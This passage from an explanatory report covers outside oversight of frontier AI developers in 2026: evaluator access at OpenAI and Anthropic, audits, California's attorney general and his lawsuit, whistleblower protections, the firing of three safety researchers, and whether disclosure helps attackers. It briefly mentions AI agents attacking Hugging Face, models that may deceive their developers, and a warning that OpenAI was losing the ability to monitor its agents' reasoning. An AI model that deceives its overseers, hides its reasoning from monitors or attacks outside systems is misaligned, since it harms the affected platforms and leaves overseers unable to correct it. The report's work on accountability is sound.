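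| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve who joins each assessment team and which staff the team meets. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the blogger thezvi reaches a similar conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, while praising the choice of evaluators. He points out that they cannot read the company's internal chat and that none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

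By this standard, OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise by November, although it had started something useful. The missing task is the most relevant to release decisions. Apollo's work could reveal that a model deceives its developers, but nobody in the programme will check whether leadership overruled its safety advisers. Anthropic gives METR a much better chance to study that kind of question, because METR's remit includes the company's practices. But neither company has announced anything that would let an evaluator stop a release, and both choose their own evaluators.

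### Audits and legal powers

An auditor compares what a company does with a standard. AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has proposed four levels of assurance for such audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the proposal had 47 co-authors, who argued that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to information the public cannot see.

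From January 2028, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. This will be a real improvement on laws that only require disclosure. But a compliance audit only tests whether a company has followed the rules that apply to it. If a company's framework does not identify who approves a release, an auditor may find that the company has fully complied without the public learning who made the decision.

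Keeping an evaluator's questions secret can also protect the test, because a company that knows them could train its model to answer them well. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this secrecy to matter most for tests of hacking ability and for evaluations by governments, which may not want to show a company what they are looking for.

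California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has rights over OpenAI that an ordinary outsider lacks. Under the memorandum, senior company staff must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide any material amendments to the SSC's contract and timely information about its operations. If the company plans a major structural change, such as a change of control, the state can demand all the material facts and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The right to charge the nonprofit for experts does not cover ordinary safety decisions, and no clause explicitly lets the state inspect logs or watch a test.

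Bonta has also used his general powers. At the end of September 2026, his office subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents beyond the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's claim that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about such incidents. The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications.

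*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. No court has tested the allegations. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could produce a fuller account through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. A settlement could end discovery before the public learned much. The dispute is about what OpenAI should have handed over after an incident, and a clause in the memorandum requiring yearly tests, with access to the relevant logs, would have settled some of it in advance.

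The memorandum also requires OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission. In September, Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for the first one. Four of them concern the SSC directly:

- which decisions OpenAI counts as "safety and security"
- when the committee has required changes or delayed a model, what part it played before the Hugging Face attack, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon
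- how much money, staff and access to technology it has, in specific numbers
- how and when OpenAI told it about safety incidents

The group also wants to know how directors who sit on both boards manage their two duties, how the company decides that a director is independent, and whether the nonprofit's powers would survive a stock market listing. Finally, it asks about the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Good answers would give the public names, dates and numbers, but they would still be OpenAI's own account. The company could strengthen them by letting an outside auditor compare the report with the committee's minutes.

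### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees may know that a control exists only on paper long before an auditor arrives. The right engineer might have told Ines about the backup route in five minutes. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting violations, which added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Informal questions are useful because an engineer who notices one odd approval is often unsure whether anyone has broken a rule.

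California's SB 53 gives some legal protection to employees who report safety concerns. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The protection leaves out many engineers, and the law does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom staff may report.

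In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing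 them.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. The assessors' arrival in November supports that last claim, though the terms were narrower than Altman had promised.

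The public cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. But the company could let an independent reviewer read the file. The SSC, which received the researchers' letter, could appoint the reviewer, who would report only whether the evidence supported the stated reason and whether OpenAI had applied the same rules to other staff.

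The dismissals can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, even if they were justified. An engineer who does not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. A company should therefore give staff a written list of what they may share and a written promise not to punish anyone who keeps to it. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV.

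Under OpenAI's terms, as quoted by thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It is reasonable to want confirmation, since employees can be mistaken. But if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a weekend, and Apollo could not establish this independently, it would need confirmation from the company at fault. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers can at least learn that a gap exists.

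### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Companies object that an honest account of their safeguards would help people defeat them, and they are clearly partly right. If Dana's company had announced that its backup system ignored the approval rules, a thief would have known to start there. Publishing the names of the people who approve exports would help someone who wanted to bribe, threaten or impersonate them.

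Little of what outsiders most need to know would help a thief. A thief gains almost nothing from learning that exports require two approvals, that the chief executive accepted the residual risk of a particular model, or that the SSC delayed a release by three weeks. A well-designed approval system should withstand an attacker who knows the rule, because a second person must still approve. The owner of a release decision is usually a senior executive whose name is already public, and the people who hold the hardware keys can stay anonymous.

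A trusted outsider can inspect what a developer does not publish. In its review of a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, METR compared Anthropic's public and unredacted versions and judged the redactions justified. Readers could then put more trust in a text they could not see in full. This works only if the reviewer's job includes assessing what was left out. The February 2026 report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic did not publish, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

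Giving an outsider deep access also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) assigns one of six confidentiality levels to its material, lets only the researchers testing an unreleased model see its answers, and trains new staff with mock questioning. It still had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can reasonably require evaluators to work on its machines, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. It has a much weaker case for choosing which employees they may question, since that protects the company from embarrassment at least as much as it protects the model weights from theft.

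Delaying publication solves most of the remaining problem. Dana's company should not disclose the backup route until it has closed it. It could then publish the date of the test, how many accounts and methods the test covered, that one method worked, and how many days the repair took. None of this would help a thief, and customers and regulators would learn that somebody had looked properly and found a fault.
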